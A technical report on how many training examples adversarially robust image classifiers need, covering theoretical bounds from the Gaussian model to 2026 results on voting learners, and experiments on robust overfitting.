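Suppose d = 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = d^(1/4), or about 7.4. This noise level is higher than the 1% guarantees allow, so even ordinary learning needs a few examples.

Averaging n examples gives each weight its correct value plus random noise with standard deviation s = σ/√n. With one example, s is 7.4 and about 45% of the weights have the wrong sign. The classifier still gets 84% of clean inputs right, because it adds up 3,072 terms and the noise largely cancels.

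The noise in the weights does not cancel under an ℓ∞ attack. As in the linear case described earlier, the attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. Weights learned from one example have an average absolute value of about 6, compared with 1 for perfect weights. An attack with ε = 0.25 therefore lowers the score by about 1.5 per feature, while the real signal contributes 1.

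If g is a standard normal variable, E denotes an average and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the robust error is approximately

Φ(−d^(1/4)(1 − εE|1 + sg|)/√(1 + s²)).

Setting ε = 0 gives the clean error. The results are:

| Training examples | Clean error | Robust error, ε = 0.25 | Robust error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 69% | 98% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 26% | 80% |
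| 10 | 0.2% | 8% | 53% |
| 20 | below 0.01% | 1.0% | 20% |
| 50 | below 0.01% | 0.02% | 1.9% |

Reaching an error of 1% takes about 6 examples without an attack, 20 with ε = 0.25 and just over 60 with ε = 0.5. With unlimited data, all three errors would be about 0.01% or less, so the high robust errors in the table come entirely from a lack of data.

The formula also shows where ε²√d comes from. The robust error falls below 50% when εE|1 + sg| is less than 1. For noisy weights, E|1 + sg| is about 0.8s, so s must be below about 1.25/ε. Since s² = σ²/n = √d/n, n must exceed about 0.64ε²√d.

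The √d in this expression is the variance of the noise, σ². An ordinary learner with more features can tolerate more noise in each one because it averages over all of them. A robust learner cannot rely on that averaging, so it needs enough examples to reduce the noise in the individual weights.

### Why a better learning method would not help much

The proof of the lower bound draws each entry of θ from a standard normal distribution. Let z be the average of the training examples after multiplying each by its label. The best estimate of θ is then

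m = nz/(σ² + n),

which is closer to zero than z because the data is noisy. For someone who knows only the training data, a new example from class +1 follows a normal distribution centred at m. One from class −1 follows a distribution of the same shape centred at −m.

If no entry of m is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract m from every example of class +1 and add it to every example of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so every classifier is wrong half the time on average, regardless of its training data, size or computing power.

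This attack uses only two perturbations, one for each class. The attacker can compute them from the training data without knowing the classifier or the true θ, and they are effective against every learning method.

More data eventually stops the attack, because m grows as the evidence accumulates. Each entry of m has a standard deviation of √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d standard normal variables is very unlikely to exceed 2√(2 log d). The attack therefore almost always fits within the budget if

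n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d).

In the worked example with ε = 0.25, the right-hand side is only about 0.05, so the theorem doesn't rule out learning from just one example. With the same budget and σ = d^(1/4), it would start to rule that out at nearly 4 million features. The theorem explains how the need for data grows, but a developer can't use it to work out how many photographs to collect.

It may also not apply to photographs. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images might contain much less noise, or that a learner might have useful prior information about θ, for example through the design of its network. Unlabelled or generated images could also provide such information. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers on training data and robustness. They conclude that robust models need more examples, especially in high dimensions, but that most of the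 formal results rely on simple artificial data with unrealistic assumptions.

Training on many similar tasks does not necessarily remove the gap. Kumano proves that it remains for the linear transformers described earlier, which learn a new task from labelled examples in their input. Even with the best possible settings for a fixed number of layers, they need order √d examples to get close to the lowest possible robust error, while one example is enough for ordinary prediction. In this setting, the noise does not grow with d, but the budget is almost as large as the signal in each feature.

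### Features with only two values

A different kind of noise can remove the gap. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every feature is +1 or −1. Each of the two classes has a pattern of d such values, and one pattern is the negative of the other. Each feature matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is small.

For example, suppose d = 3,072 and each feature matches the pattern 63% of the time. A linear classifier that uses one training example as its weights has a clean error of about 0.003%, but its error under an attack with ε = 0.1 is about 94%.

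Schmidt and colleagues prove that a linear classifier needs at least order ε²d/log d examples to be robust. For budgets where a linear classifier can succeed, this bound is at most about √d/log d, much as in the normal model. Once ε exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one-sixth, even with unlimited data.

Rounding each feature to the nearer of its two values, as in Nakkiran's example, undoes any perturbation when ε is below 1, so adding this step makes the classifier trained on one example as accurate under attack as on clean inputs. Ordinary learning needs a similar number of examples in the two models, so that number is a poor predictor of how many a robust model will need.

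### Tests on digits and photographs

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They tested the networks with 20 steps of PGD. They kept the best result over several training budgets and network sizes for each test budget and training subset size. The largest training budget gave the best robust accuracy at almost every test budget, unlike in Wang and Zhang's one-step experiments.

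On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. This is weak evidence that robust learning is slower, because the highest possible robust accuracy may be lower than the highest possible clean accuracy. The SVHN results are stronger evidence because that dataset has more than 600,000 training images, enough to see both accuracies level off. Clean accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer images than robust accuracy needed to reach its own.

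To test the rounding idea on MNIST, they replaced the network's first layer with a fixed one that measures how far each pixel exceeds a low threshold and a high one. The network then needed significantly fewer images to become robust. At ε = 0.1, the new layer gave nearly the best robustness known at the time, with no other change to the network or its training. The original network could have learned this layer from data, so the fixed layer probably helped because the network no longer had to learn it.

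The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values. Success on MNIST at a large budget is therefore a poor guide to how much data robust training on photographs needs.

### More pixels and larger weights

Yin and colleagues studied how the perturbation budget affects the gap between training and test performance, without assuming a particular data distribution. They used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of classifiers can fit random labels. If this complexity is high, some classifier in the set may do much better on the training data than on new data.

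For linear classifiers whose weights satisfy ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, an ℓ∞ attack raises this measure by at most

εW·d^(1/q)/√n, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

They prove that this is the correct size up to a constant factor, unless the ordinary complexity is already larger. The extra term again comes from the attacker's term, ε‖w‖₁. If the ℓ2 norm of the weights is limited to W (p = 2), ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W√d, so the extra term grows with √d. If the ℓ1 norm is limited instead (p = 1), the extra term does not depend on d.

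For CIFAR-10-sized images with W = 1 and an ℓ2 limit, the extra term falls to 0.05 at about 1,200 examples when the budget is 8/255, and at about 4,800 when it is 16/255. With an ℓ1 limit and the same W, the term would be below 0.05 with one example at 8/255 and two at 16/255. But an ℓ1 limit of 1 is much stricter than an ℓ2 limit of 1, so it could also make the classifier less accurate.

Yin and colleagues find the same √d term for neural networks, whereas a comparable bound without an attacker depends on d only logarithmically. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the linear analysis to attacks in any ℓp norm and determines when the extra dependence on dimension appears. These results concern the largest gap for any classifier in the set, so a good training method may need fewer examples.

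Yin and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by making versions of MNIST with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels per image. They trained linear classifiers on 1,000 images and found that the robust generalisation gap was larger when the images had more pixels.

However, this experiment also changed the effective budget. The largest version of each image replaced every original pixel with four copies at half its value, which kept the image's ℓ2 norm the same. For a linear classifier, an attack of ε on those copies is equivalent to one of 2ε on the original pixel. If the copies had kept the full value, the robust learning problem would have been the same as before. Higher resolution therefore doesn't automatically require more examples, but it does when the signal in each pixel becomes weaker relative to the budget.

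Penalising the ℓ1 norm of the weights reduced the gap for the linear classifiers and for a four-layer network trained on all of MNIST. This fits the theory, but the gap can also shrink because training accuracy falls, so a smaller gap alone does not mean that a model is more robust.

### Classes with room between them

When two classes overlap, as in the normal model, robust learning needs more data partly because the task itself is harder under attack. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, derived the fastest rates at which a learner can approach the lowest possible robust error in this model, under a wide range of attacks that includes every ℓp norm. The excess error above that minimum shrinks in proportion to d/n and also depends on a signal-to-noise ratio that accounts for the attack. The lower this ratio, the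 more examples the learner needs.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) restates the result as two bounds. The excess clean error is at most of order d/n times the lowest possible clean error, while the excess robust error can be at least of order d/n times the lowest possible robust error. The proven gap therefore depends on how much higher the lowest possible robust error is than the lowest possible clean error.

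Bhattacharjee and colleagues then studied the case where both of these minimum errors are zero because some linear classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They found that the number of examples needed for robust learning in this case depends on how much room the attack leaves between the classes.

Robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning even when a boundary exists that keeps the full distance ε from both classes. For a target error α, any method provably needs at least order d/α examples on some data of this kind. Ordinary learning needs only order 1/α if the classes are not too close together compared with the overall spread of the data. Many boundaries separate the clean examples, but only one keeps distance ε from both classes. To locate it, the learner must see enough examples near the edges of the classes, and the number required grows with d.

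If the attack leaves a margin γ between the boundary and the nearest attacked input, a simple form of adversarial training avoids this. It attacks each training example in turn. If the current classifier gets the attacked version wrong, the method multiplies that version by its label and adds it to the weights. It needs at most order

(D/γ)²/α

examples, where D is the largest distance between any two attacked inputs. This expression doesn't contain d, although D can itself grow with ε√d for an ℓ∞ attack.

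The guarantee gets much weaker as the budget ε approaches the original margin. Suppose the nearest clean example is a distance M from the boundary, so the margin left after an ℓ2 attack is γ = M − ε. If ε rises from 50% to 90% of M, γ falls from 0.5M to 0.1M, and the number of examples needed for the guarantee rises by a factor of at least 25.

Distances measured by Yang and colleagues suggest that the classes in CIFAR-10 are separated at the usual budgets, but a linear classifier can't separate them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend their positive result to kernel classifiers, which are linear after a transformation of the input, but leave extending the lower bound to future work. However, the transformation can turn a small perturbation of the input into a large one that uses up the margin.

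Accepting slightly weaker robustness can also reduce the need for data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers models that have to resist most perturbations within the budget instead of all of them. It constructs a set of classifiers for which this takes at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, even if the model may fail on only a very small share of perturbations. That could be good enough against random noise, but it is much less reassuring against an attacker, who will look for the perturbations that make the model fail.

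### When more data lowers clean accuracy

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, found that more training data improves an adversarially trained model's clean accuracy when the perturbation budget is small but can reduce it when the budget is large.

A single feature is enough to see why. Suppose its value times the label has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the classifier can give it any weight w between −1 and 1. Min and colleagues use the loss −ywx. If u is the average of yx over the training data, adversarial training chooses the w that maximises

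wu − ε|w|.

The best weight is +1 if u is above ε, −1 if it is below −ε, and zero in between. Averaged over possible training sets, the weight changes as follows:

| Training examples | Average weight, ε = 0.5 | Average weight, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With the smaller budget, more data gives stronger evidence that the feature is useful, but with the larger one it gives stronger evidence that an attacker can reverse the feature. Training with the larger budget therefore drops the feature as data is added, and the clean loss rises. Dropping it is correct, since a classifier trained on little data uses the feature only because the sample makes it look stronger than it is.

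Min and colleagues also describe a middle range of budgets, just below the mean of the feature, where more data first helps, then hurts and then helps again. Their proof for this loss seems to contain a mistake. It uses a formula that reverses the weight when u is between −ε and ε, although a weight of zero gives a lower training loss. With the correct weight, more data always helps in this example if ε is below 1, but it still hurts at larger budgets.

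The middle range may still exist for other losses. Min and colleagues ran simulations that counted classification errors instead, with a mean and standard deviation of 1. For budgets between 0.7 and 1, the clean error rose and then fell as they added data. In a separate test with a support vector machine, more data raised the clean loss at a budget of 0.7, even though the mean of each feature was 1.

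Their other theoretical example has N columns, each containing one point from each class. The two points in a column are closer together than the perturbation budget, so if one is in the training data, a classifier that is robust around it must mislabel the other. Each new column in the training data therefore adds an error. With 10 columns, the average clean error is 5% after one training example and 33% after ten, and it approaches 50% as the data grows.

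This can happen only if the budget is larger than the distance between examples of different classes. As described earlier, the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are much farther apart than 16/255, so there is no sign that this problem affects training at 8/255 or 16/255.

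## Is the extra need for examples unavoidable?

Two papers from August and September 2026 prove that when a guarantee has to cover every data distribution, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. But both proofs use a majority vote over many adversarially trained models, because a single model can fail however much data it has. On some kinds of data, including the normally distributed classes in the previous section, robust learning still needs more examples.

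### Guarantees for every distribution

Schmidt and colleagues proved their gap for one family of distributions. Learning theorists more often ask how many examples are enough for any distribution. They fix a class of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers or all networks with a given architecture, and a set of allowed perturbations for each input. Given n examples, the learner must with high probability produce a classifier whose robust error is at most α above the lowest in the class. The number of examples needed depends on whether some classifier in the class has zero robust error.

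It also depends on the VC dimension, v, which measures how flexible the class is. Specifically, v is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. In a plane, a straight line can label three points that aren't all in a row in all eight ways, but no set of four points can be labeled in all sixteen. Linear classifiers in a plane therefore have v = 3, and in d dimensions they have v = d + 1.

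Ordinary learning needs on the order of v/α examples if the class contains a perfect classifier and v/α² if it doesn't. With v = 10 and α = 1%, that is about 1,000 examples in the first case and 100,000 in the second, ignoring constants. A learner can nearly match these rates just by choosing the classifier with the fewest errors on the training data.

The robust version of this rule, robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), chooses the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training data. Adversarial training only approximates RERM, because PGD may not find the worst perturbation and gradient descent may not find the best weights.

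### How RERM can fail with any amount of data

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that RERM can fail even when v = 1 and the class contains a perfect robust classifier.

The example uses 300 images whose perturbation balls don't overlap, all with the true label +1. Each classifier in the class has 100 weak images. It labels a single point in the ball around each weak image −1, and labels everything else +1. No two classifiers share a point labeled −1, and every possible choice of 100 weak images occurs in the class.

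The VC dimension is 1 because no two points can receive all four combinations of labels. Two points that belong to the same classifier always get the same label, and two that belong to different classifiers are never both labelled −1. A point that belongs to no classifier is always labelled +1.

Now suppose the data come from 200 of the 300 images, and the learner isn't told which 200. One classifier in the class is robust on all of them. After 100 training examples, RERM returns a classifier that is robust on every training image, so its 100 weak images are all outside the training set. At least half of the images outside the training set are among the 200, so on average at least 50 of the 200 are weak. The robust error is then at least 25%, although the clean error is zero.

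More examples would solve this problem, because the training set would eventually include nearly all 200 images. Montasser and colleagues therefore combined infinitely many such classes, with ever more images, so that for every sample size there is a distribution on which RERM fails. The same argument applies to every proper learner, meaning any method that must choose a classifier from the class.

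An improper learner, which may output something outside the class, can easily avoid the problem. In the example, a majority vote over any three different classifiers gives the label +1 everywhere, because at most one of them mislabels any given point. The vote has no robust error, but no classifier in the class gives the same labels.

Digital images limit how badly RERM can fail, because each image has only finitely many perturbations. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) cites a result by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour that, with N perturbations per image, a single RERM needs at most order v·log N/α examples, up to smaller factors. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so log₂ N is about 12,600. At 16/255 it is about 15,500. This bound is thousands of times larger than the one for ordinary learning,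 but doubling the budget raises it by only about 23%.

### The first bound for improper learners

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can succeed for every class with a finite VC dimension. Their method runs RERM on small subsets of the training data and combines the resulting classifiers by boosting, which adds them one at a time to correct the remaining mistakes. It stops when the classifiers' majority vote is right on every perturbation of every training example. A small part of the training data is enough to reconstruct the vote, which limits how far it can overfit.

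If the class contains a perfect classifier, this takes on the order of v·v*/α examples, up to logarithmic factors. Here v* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers for which every combination of labels occurs at some input. For linear classifiers v* is about as large as v, but for some classes it can reach 2^(v+1) − 1. With v = 10 and α = 1%, the bound could be about 2 million examples, compared with 1,000 for ordinary learning.

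For seven years it was unclear whether robust learning needed so many examples or the proof was too weak. In 2022 the same three researchers found a measure that determines the number of examples needed for each combination of class and perturbation set. They conjectured that it is at most on the order of v.

### The proofs of 2026

Montasser proved the conjecture in August 2026. With a perfect classifier in the class, order v/α examples are enough for any perturbation set. The method is a form of bagging, a standard technique that trains many models on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote:

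1. Pick a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with repetition, from the first t training examples.
3. Run RERM on this resample.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times and let the resulting classifiers vote.

An attacker can fool the vote only with a single perturbation that fools half of the classifiers at once. This is much harder than fooling one classifier if the classifiers have different weaknesses.

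To prove that such perturbations are rare, Montasser fixes one perturbation for each possible input in advance. Classifying only these altered inputs is an ordinary learning problem with a VC dimension of at most v, so RERM usually classifies them correctly. This holds for every way of fixing the perturbations, including choosing the most harmful one for each input. If s is the share of RERM classifiers, over random training sets, that misclassify an input under its most harmful perturbation, then the average of s² over inputs is at most a constant times v/n, so s can reach one-half on only a fraction of inputs of order v/n. The rest of the proof extends this result from fresh training sets to resamples of a single training set.

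Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reached the same rate independently in September. They also found that the best rate is of order v/α² when no classifier in the class is perfect. Montasser's result for that case has extra logarithmic factors.

Both rates are optimal up to constant factors, because robust learning with a perturbation budget of zero is ordinary learning, which already needs this many examples in the worst case.

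### Why the vote makes few mistakes

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the case with a perfect classifier uses only counting. Their method runs RERM on every subset of the n training examples and takes a majority vote over the resulting 2ⁿ classifiers. To estimate its error on new data, they leave out one example at a time, take the vote over the subsets of the rest, and check whether an attacker can fool that vote on the example left out. They prove that the attacker can succeed on at most 60v of the n examples.

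Let k be the number of left-out examples on which the vote fails. For each one, fix a perturbation that fools the vote.

1. Half of all subsets omit a given example. Since the vote over these subsets is wrong, at least half of them produce a classifier that the fixed perturbation fools. Each of the k perturbations therefore fools at least a quarter of all 2ⁿ classifiers.
2. On average, then, a classifier is wrong on at least k/4 of the k perturbations. This is possible only if at least 1/16 of the classifiers are wrong on k/5 or more. If a smaller share were, even counting them as wrong on all k would leave the average below k/4.
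3. Record each classifier's right and wrong answers on the k perturbations as a pattern. There are 2ᵏ conceivable patterns, but a class with VC dimension v can produce at most (ek/v)ᵛ of them when k is at least v, where e ≈ 2.718. Some single pattern with at least k/5 errors must therefore come from at least a share 1/(16(ek/v)ᵛ) of all subsets.
4. If a subset contains an example, RERM makes its classifier robust on that example, so the fixed perturbation can't fool it. A subset that produces this pattern must therefore omit every example on which the pattern has an error. At most a share 2^(−k/5) of subsets omit that many specified examples.

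Steps 3 and 4 can both be true only if

2^(k/5) ≤ 16(ek/v)ᵛ.

The left side grows exponentially with k and the right side only as a power of k, so k can't be large. With v = 1, the condition fails at k = 60, where the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, and it fails for every larger k. For other values of v, the limit on k is 60v.

A new example is statistically no different from one left out, so the vote's expected robust error is at most about 60v/n. With v = 10 and 60,000 training examples, this bound is about 1%. Hanneke and Shaeiri get a guarantee that holds with high probability, not just on average, by taking a further vote over classifiers built from the first t examples, for many values of t.

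The size of the perturbation budget doesn't appear anywhere in this argument. It matters only because a larger budget may leave the class without a perfect robust classifier. If R is the lowest robust error in the class, Hanneke and Shaeiri's general bound implies that the number of examples needed is of order

v/α + Rv/α².

With v = 1,000 and α = 1%, the formula gives 100,000 examples if R = 0, 600,000 if R = 5% and 3.1 million if R = 30%, ignoring constants. The same formula applies to ordinary learning, except that R is the lowest clean error instead of the lowest robust error. The lowest robust error is usually higher and grows with the budget, so training at a large budget can still need more data. This agrees with the result of Dan and colleagues for normally distributed classes.

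### The cost in training runs

The new methods replace extra examples with extra computation. A random selection of subsets is enough, so they don't have to run RERM on all 2ⁿ, which would be impossible in practice. Montasser's method needs on the order of v* runs of RERM, plus a few more for higher confidence. Hanneke and Shaeiri's needs slightly more than that for each of about 3n/4 values of t, so Montasser's takes far less computation.

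Montasser also proves that no method can always succeed with fewer than v* calls to RERM. For every v, there are classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes at most v* − 1 calls can have a robust error above 20% with probability at least one-third, regardless of the number of training examples.

The class in this proof contains one perfect robust classifier and so many others that RERM almost never returns the perfect one. For any set of fewer than v* of the others, there are two inputs with opposite true labels, and each classifier in the set gives both inputs the same label. No combination of these classifiers can therefore distinguish the two inputs. The pairs are different in each part of the input space, so training examples from elsewhere don't help. Whichever way the learner labels the two inputs, it is wrong about half the time, and the attacker can use the input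 it gets wrong.

In ordinary learning, a vote over just three classifiers achieves the optimal rate. The next table shows how many RERM runs a robust learner could need in the worst case. Each RERM run counts as one ten-step PGD training run, which takes about as much computation as 11 ordinary training runs.

| VC dimension | Largest possible v* | Equivalent ordinary training runs |
|---|---|---|
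| 5 | 63 | 693 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 22,517 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | about 23 million |

Most familiar classes are much better than this. For linear classifiers v* is about v, and for networks of simple threshold units it is at most a power of v. The runs are also independent, so a developer can do them all at once. The 2019 boosting method has to do its steps one after another and needs on the order of nᵛ calls to RERM.

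For some classes, a single classifier can replace the majority vote. Suppose there is a number κ such that, for any vote, the class contains a classifier that agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/κ of the voters disagree. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a proper learner then needs on the order of κv·log κ/α examples. No finite κ meets this condition for the combined class on which RERM fails.

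None of these numbers is a realistic estimate for deep networks. A modern network's VC dimension is usually far larger than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so v/α is too large to be useful. The theorems also assume that RERM finds the best classifier, which adversarial training may not do, particularly at large budgets.

Voting may still be useful. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote over adversarially trained models reduces robust overfitting. Liu and colleagues got higher robust accuracy by combining three models, but all three came from a single training run on the full dataset, so their experiment didn't test resampling.

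### Why the gap for normally distributed data remains

The new theorems don't contradict the √d gap that Schmidt and colleagues proved. The theorems compare the two tasks on their hardest distributions, while Schmidt and colleagues compare them on a distribution that is very easy for ordinary learning.

Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of order d, so the worst-case guarantee is of order d/α for both tasks. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image and α = 1%, that is about 300,000 examples, even when the class contains a perfect classifier. The two tasks in the previous section's worked example needed about 6 and 20 examples, both far below the guarantee, so these numbers can differ without violating it.

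The lower bound of Bhattacharjee and colleagues for separable data is also consistent with this. On the data they consider, robust learning needs as many examples as it does in the worst case, while ordinary learning needs far fewer than in its own worst case.

The 2026 theorems show that robustness doesn't always multiply the amount of data needed, but they don't show that robust training on photographs needs no more data than standard training. Results for specific distributions are therefore more relevant to a developer with one particular dataset.

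A large budget can make robust learning easier. Montasser and colleagues give the extreme case of an attacker who can turn any input into any other. If a perfect robust classifier exists, all the data must have the same label, so one example is enough to learn the classifier, even if the class has infinite VC dimension. However, this classifier can't tell inputs apart because it gives them all the same label.

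### Testing at a slightly smaller budget

A developer can avoid the vote by accepting a slightly weaker guarantee. In tolerant robust learning, the attacker has a budget of ε, but theorists compare the learner with the best classifier at a larger budget of (1 + γ)ε. Gowal and colleagues used a similar margin, training at 8.8/255 and testing at 8/255, which corresponds to γ = 0.1.

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) gave the first guarantees of this kind in which the number of examples needed grows only linearly with v, but its learner was complicated. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, found a much simpler learner for the case where a perfect classifier exists. It runs RERM once at the larger budget, then gives each input the majority label that the resulting classifier assigns within a distance γε of that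 input.

In the example with 300 images, this smoothing removes every weakness, because each classifier is wrong only at isolated points. Smoothing is necessary in general. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that, even with this tolerance, every proper learner fails on some class with v = 1.

The simpler learner needs more examples. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, its sample bound is v/α times d·log(1 + 1/γ), and this extra factor is about 7,400 for a CIFAR-10 image with γ = 0.1. Montasser's bound removes the factor and needs no tolerance, but the learner behind it requires on the order of v* training runs instead of one.

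The smoothing is also unnecessary for some classes. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) shows that a tolerant version of RERM is enough for "regular" classes, which include linear classifiers with bounded weights. In the linear case, the output is an ordinary linear classifier.

### Ignoring a small share of perturbations

A second relaxation lets the classifier fail on a few perturbations of each input. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) counts an input as correct if the classifier is wrong on at most a fraction ρ of random perturbations within the budget. With ρ = 0.01, the classifier must be right on at least 99% of them.

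For a chosen small share ρ₀ of perturbations, one can construct a class in which full robustness needs on the order of log₂(1/ρ₀) examples. Ignoring a share ρ₀ of perturbations reduces this to a constant number, as in ordinary learning. But even when ρ₀ is 0.1%, the logarithm is only about 10.

*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) shows that the relaxation doesn't help in general. For every ρ below 1, there is still a class with v = 1 that no proper learner can learn. The proof adapts the earlier construction by making every classifier wrong on exactly a fraction ρ of the region around each image. Each classifier's weak points become small regions, any one of which pushes the total above ρ.

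The difficulty comes from the sharp cutoff at ρ. If the loss instead rises gradually with the share of harmful perturbations, Raman and colleagues prove that minimising it on the training data is enough to learn any class with a finite VC dimension. A single RERM also works if the learner may fail on a share ρ of perturbations but is compared with the best fully robust classifier. It then needs on the order of v/(ρ²α²) examples, up to logarithmic factors.

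This partly explains why a single adversarially trained model can be useful despite the negative result of 2019. With enough data, RERM leaves only a small share of harmful perturbations around most inputs. But reducing ρ from 10% to 1% means the guarantee requires 100 times as many examples.

Robey and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and tested them against both random perturbations and PGD:

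| Training method | Clean accuracy | Correct on at least 99% of random perturbations | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Their method kept almost all the clean accuracy and was the best of the three against random perturbations, but it gave no protection against PGD. Random changes in a space with thousands of dimensions rarely point in a harmful direction, so they are much easier to resist.

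### Requiring the true label of the altered input

All the results so far require the model to give the original label throughout the ball. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) instead requires the true label of each altered input. If a perturbation turns a frog into a deer, the correct answer under this definition is "deer". The two definitions are the same when no perturbation changes the true class, so the choice matters mainly at large budgets.

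Under this definition, whether learning is feasible can depend on the size of the budget. Gourdeau and colleagues study inputs of d bits, with an attacker who can flip up to ε of them, and very simple rules called monotone conjunctions, which output "yes" only if every bit in a certain list is 1. Even if all inputs are equally likely, the number of examples needed to learn such rules robustly grows at least as fast as 2^ε.

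For example, suppose the list contains 20 bits and the attacker can flip 10. Only about one input in a million gets a "yes", so a model that always answers "no" has almost perfect clean accuracy. But about 59% of inputs have at least 10 of the 20 bits set to 1, and the attacker can turn each of these into a "yes" by flipping the rest. A robust model has to learn which 20 bits matter, but a few thousand training examples would probably all be "no" and contain almost no information about them.

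Gourdeau and colleagues prove that the number of examples needs to grow only as a power of d when the budget is small, meaning the attacker can flip at most about log d bits. Their result covers a broader family of rules (decision lists with conditions of a fixed maximum length) and any distribution that gives similar probabilities to neighbouring inputs. For d = 1,024, log₂ d is 10, and 2^budget rises from 1,024 at a budget of 10 bits to about 10^15 at 50 bits.

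Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, proves that without a restriction on the distribution, no non-trivial class is robustly learnable under this definition, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. The data may never include the inputs one flip away from the training examples, so the learner has no way to find out their true labels. The 2026 theorems avoid this problem because they use the original input's label, which the training data always include.

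*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) shows that a learner who can also request the true labels of inputs near its training examples still faces the exponential growth for conjunctions. Gourdeau shows that many classes become learnable under every distribution with a more powerful query, in which the learner asks whether its model is right everywhere within the attacker's budget of a training example and receives a counterexample if it isn't. If the queries cover a smaller distance than the attacker's budget, learning under every distribution is impossible for many classes, including conjunctions.

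## Does more data restore accuracy and robustness in practice?

At the usual perturbation budgets, more data restores some of the lost clean accuracy and improves robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a large network trained with 50 million generated images had about 8 points more clean accuracy and 14 points more robust accuracy than an earlier one trained without them. Robust models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary models trained with the same extra images, and nobody seems to have shown similar gains at 16/255.

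### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks often get worse if they train for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust accuracy on test images throughout training. On CIFAR-10 it peaked soon after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped. It then declined, even though the loss on attacked training images kept improving. This is robust overfitting, and it happened on all four datasets they tried:

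| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The final ImageNet figure is approximate because accuracy varied a lot over the last few epochs. The accuracy of ordinary networks rarely declines like this, so developers usually train them for as long as they can.

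The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the copy of the network from the point in training when it performed best. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to find that point without looking at the test images. For a small network on CIFAR-10, the copy they chose had 53.1% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 53.3% of the copy that did best on the test images.

Early stopping rivals more elaborate methods partly because some of those methods already depended on it. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, but this fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same type of network and attack. TRADES may still be slightly more robust. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues used early stopping for both methods and a stronger test, and found TRADES about 1 point more robust but 2 points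 less accurate on clean images.

Rice and colleagues also tried several standard cures for overfitting on the small CIFAR-10 network:

| Remedy | Robust accuracy at the end | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout (blanking out part of each image) | 51.2% | 53.3% |
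| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| 500,000 extra unlabelled images | 52.9% | 59.8% |

Only the extra images clearly raised peak accuracy. With them, accuracy fluctuated late in training instead of steadily declining, so early stopping was still useful. Smoother learning-rate schedules lowered the peak, and wider networks raised it but still overfitted.

### How a correct extra example can raise clean error

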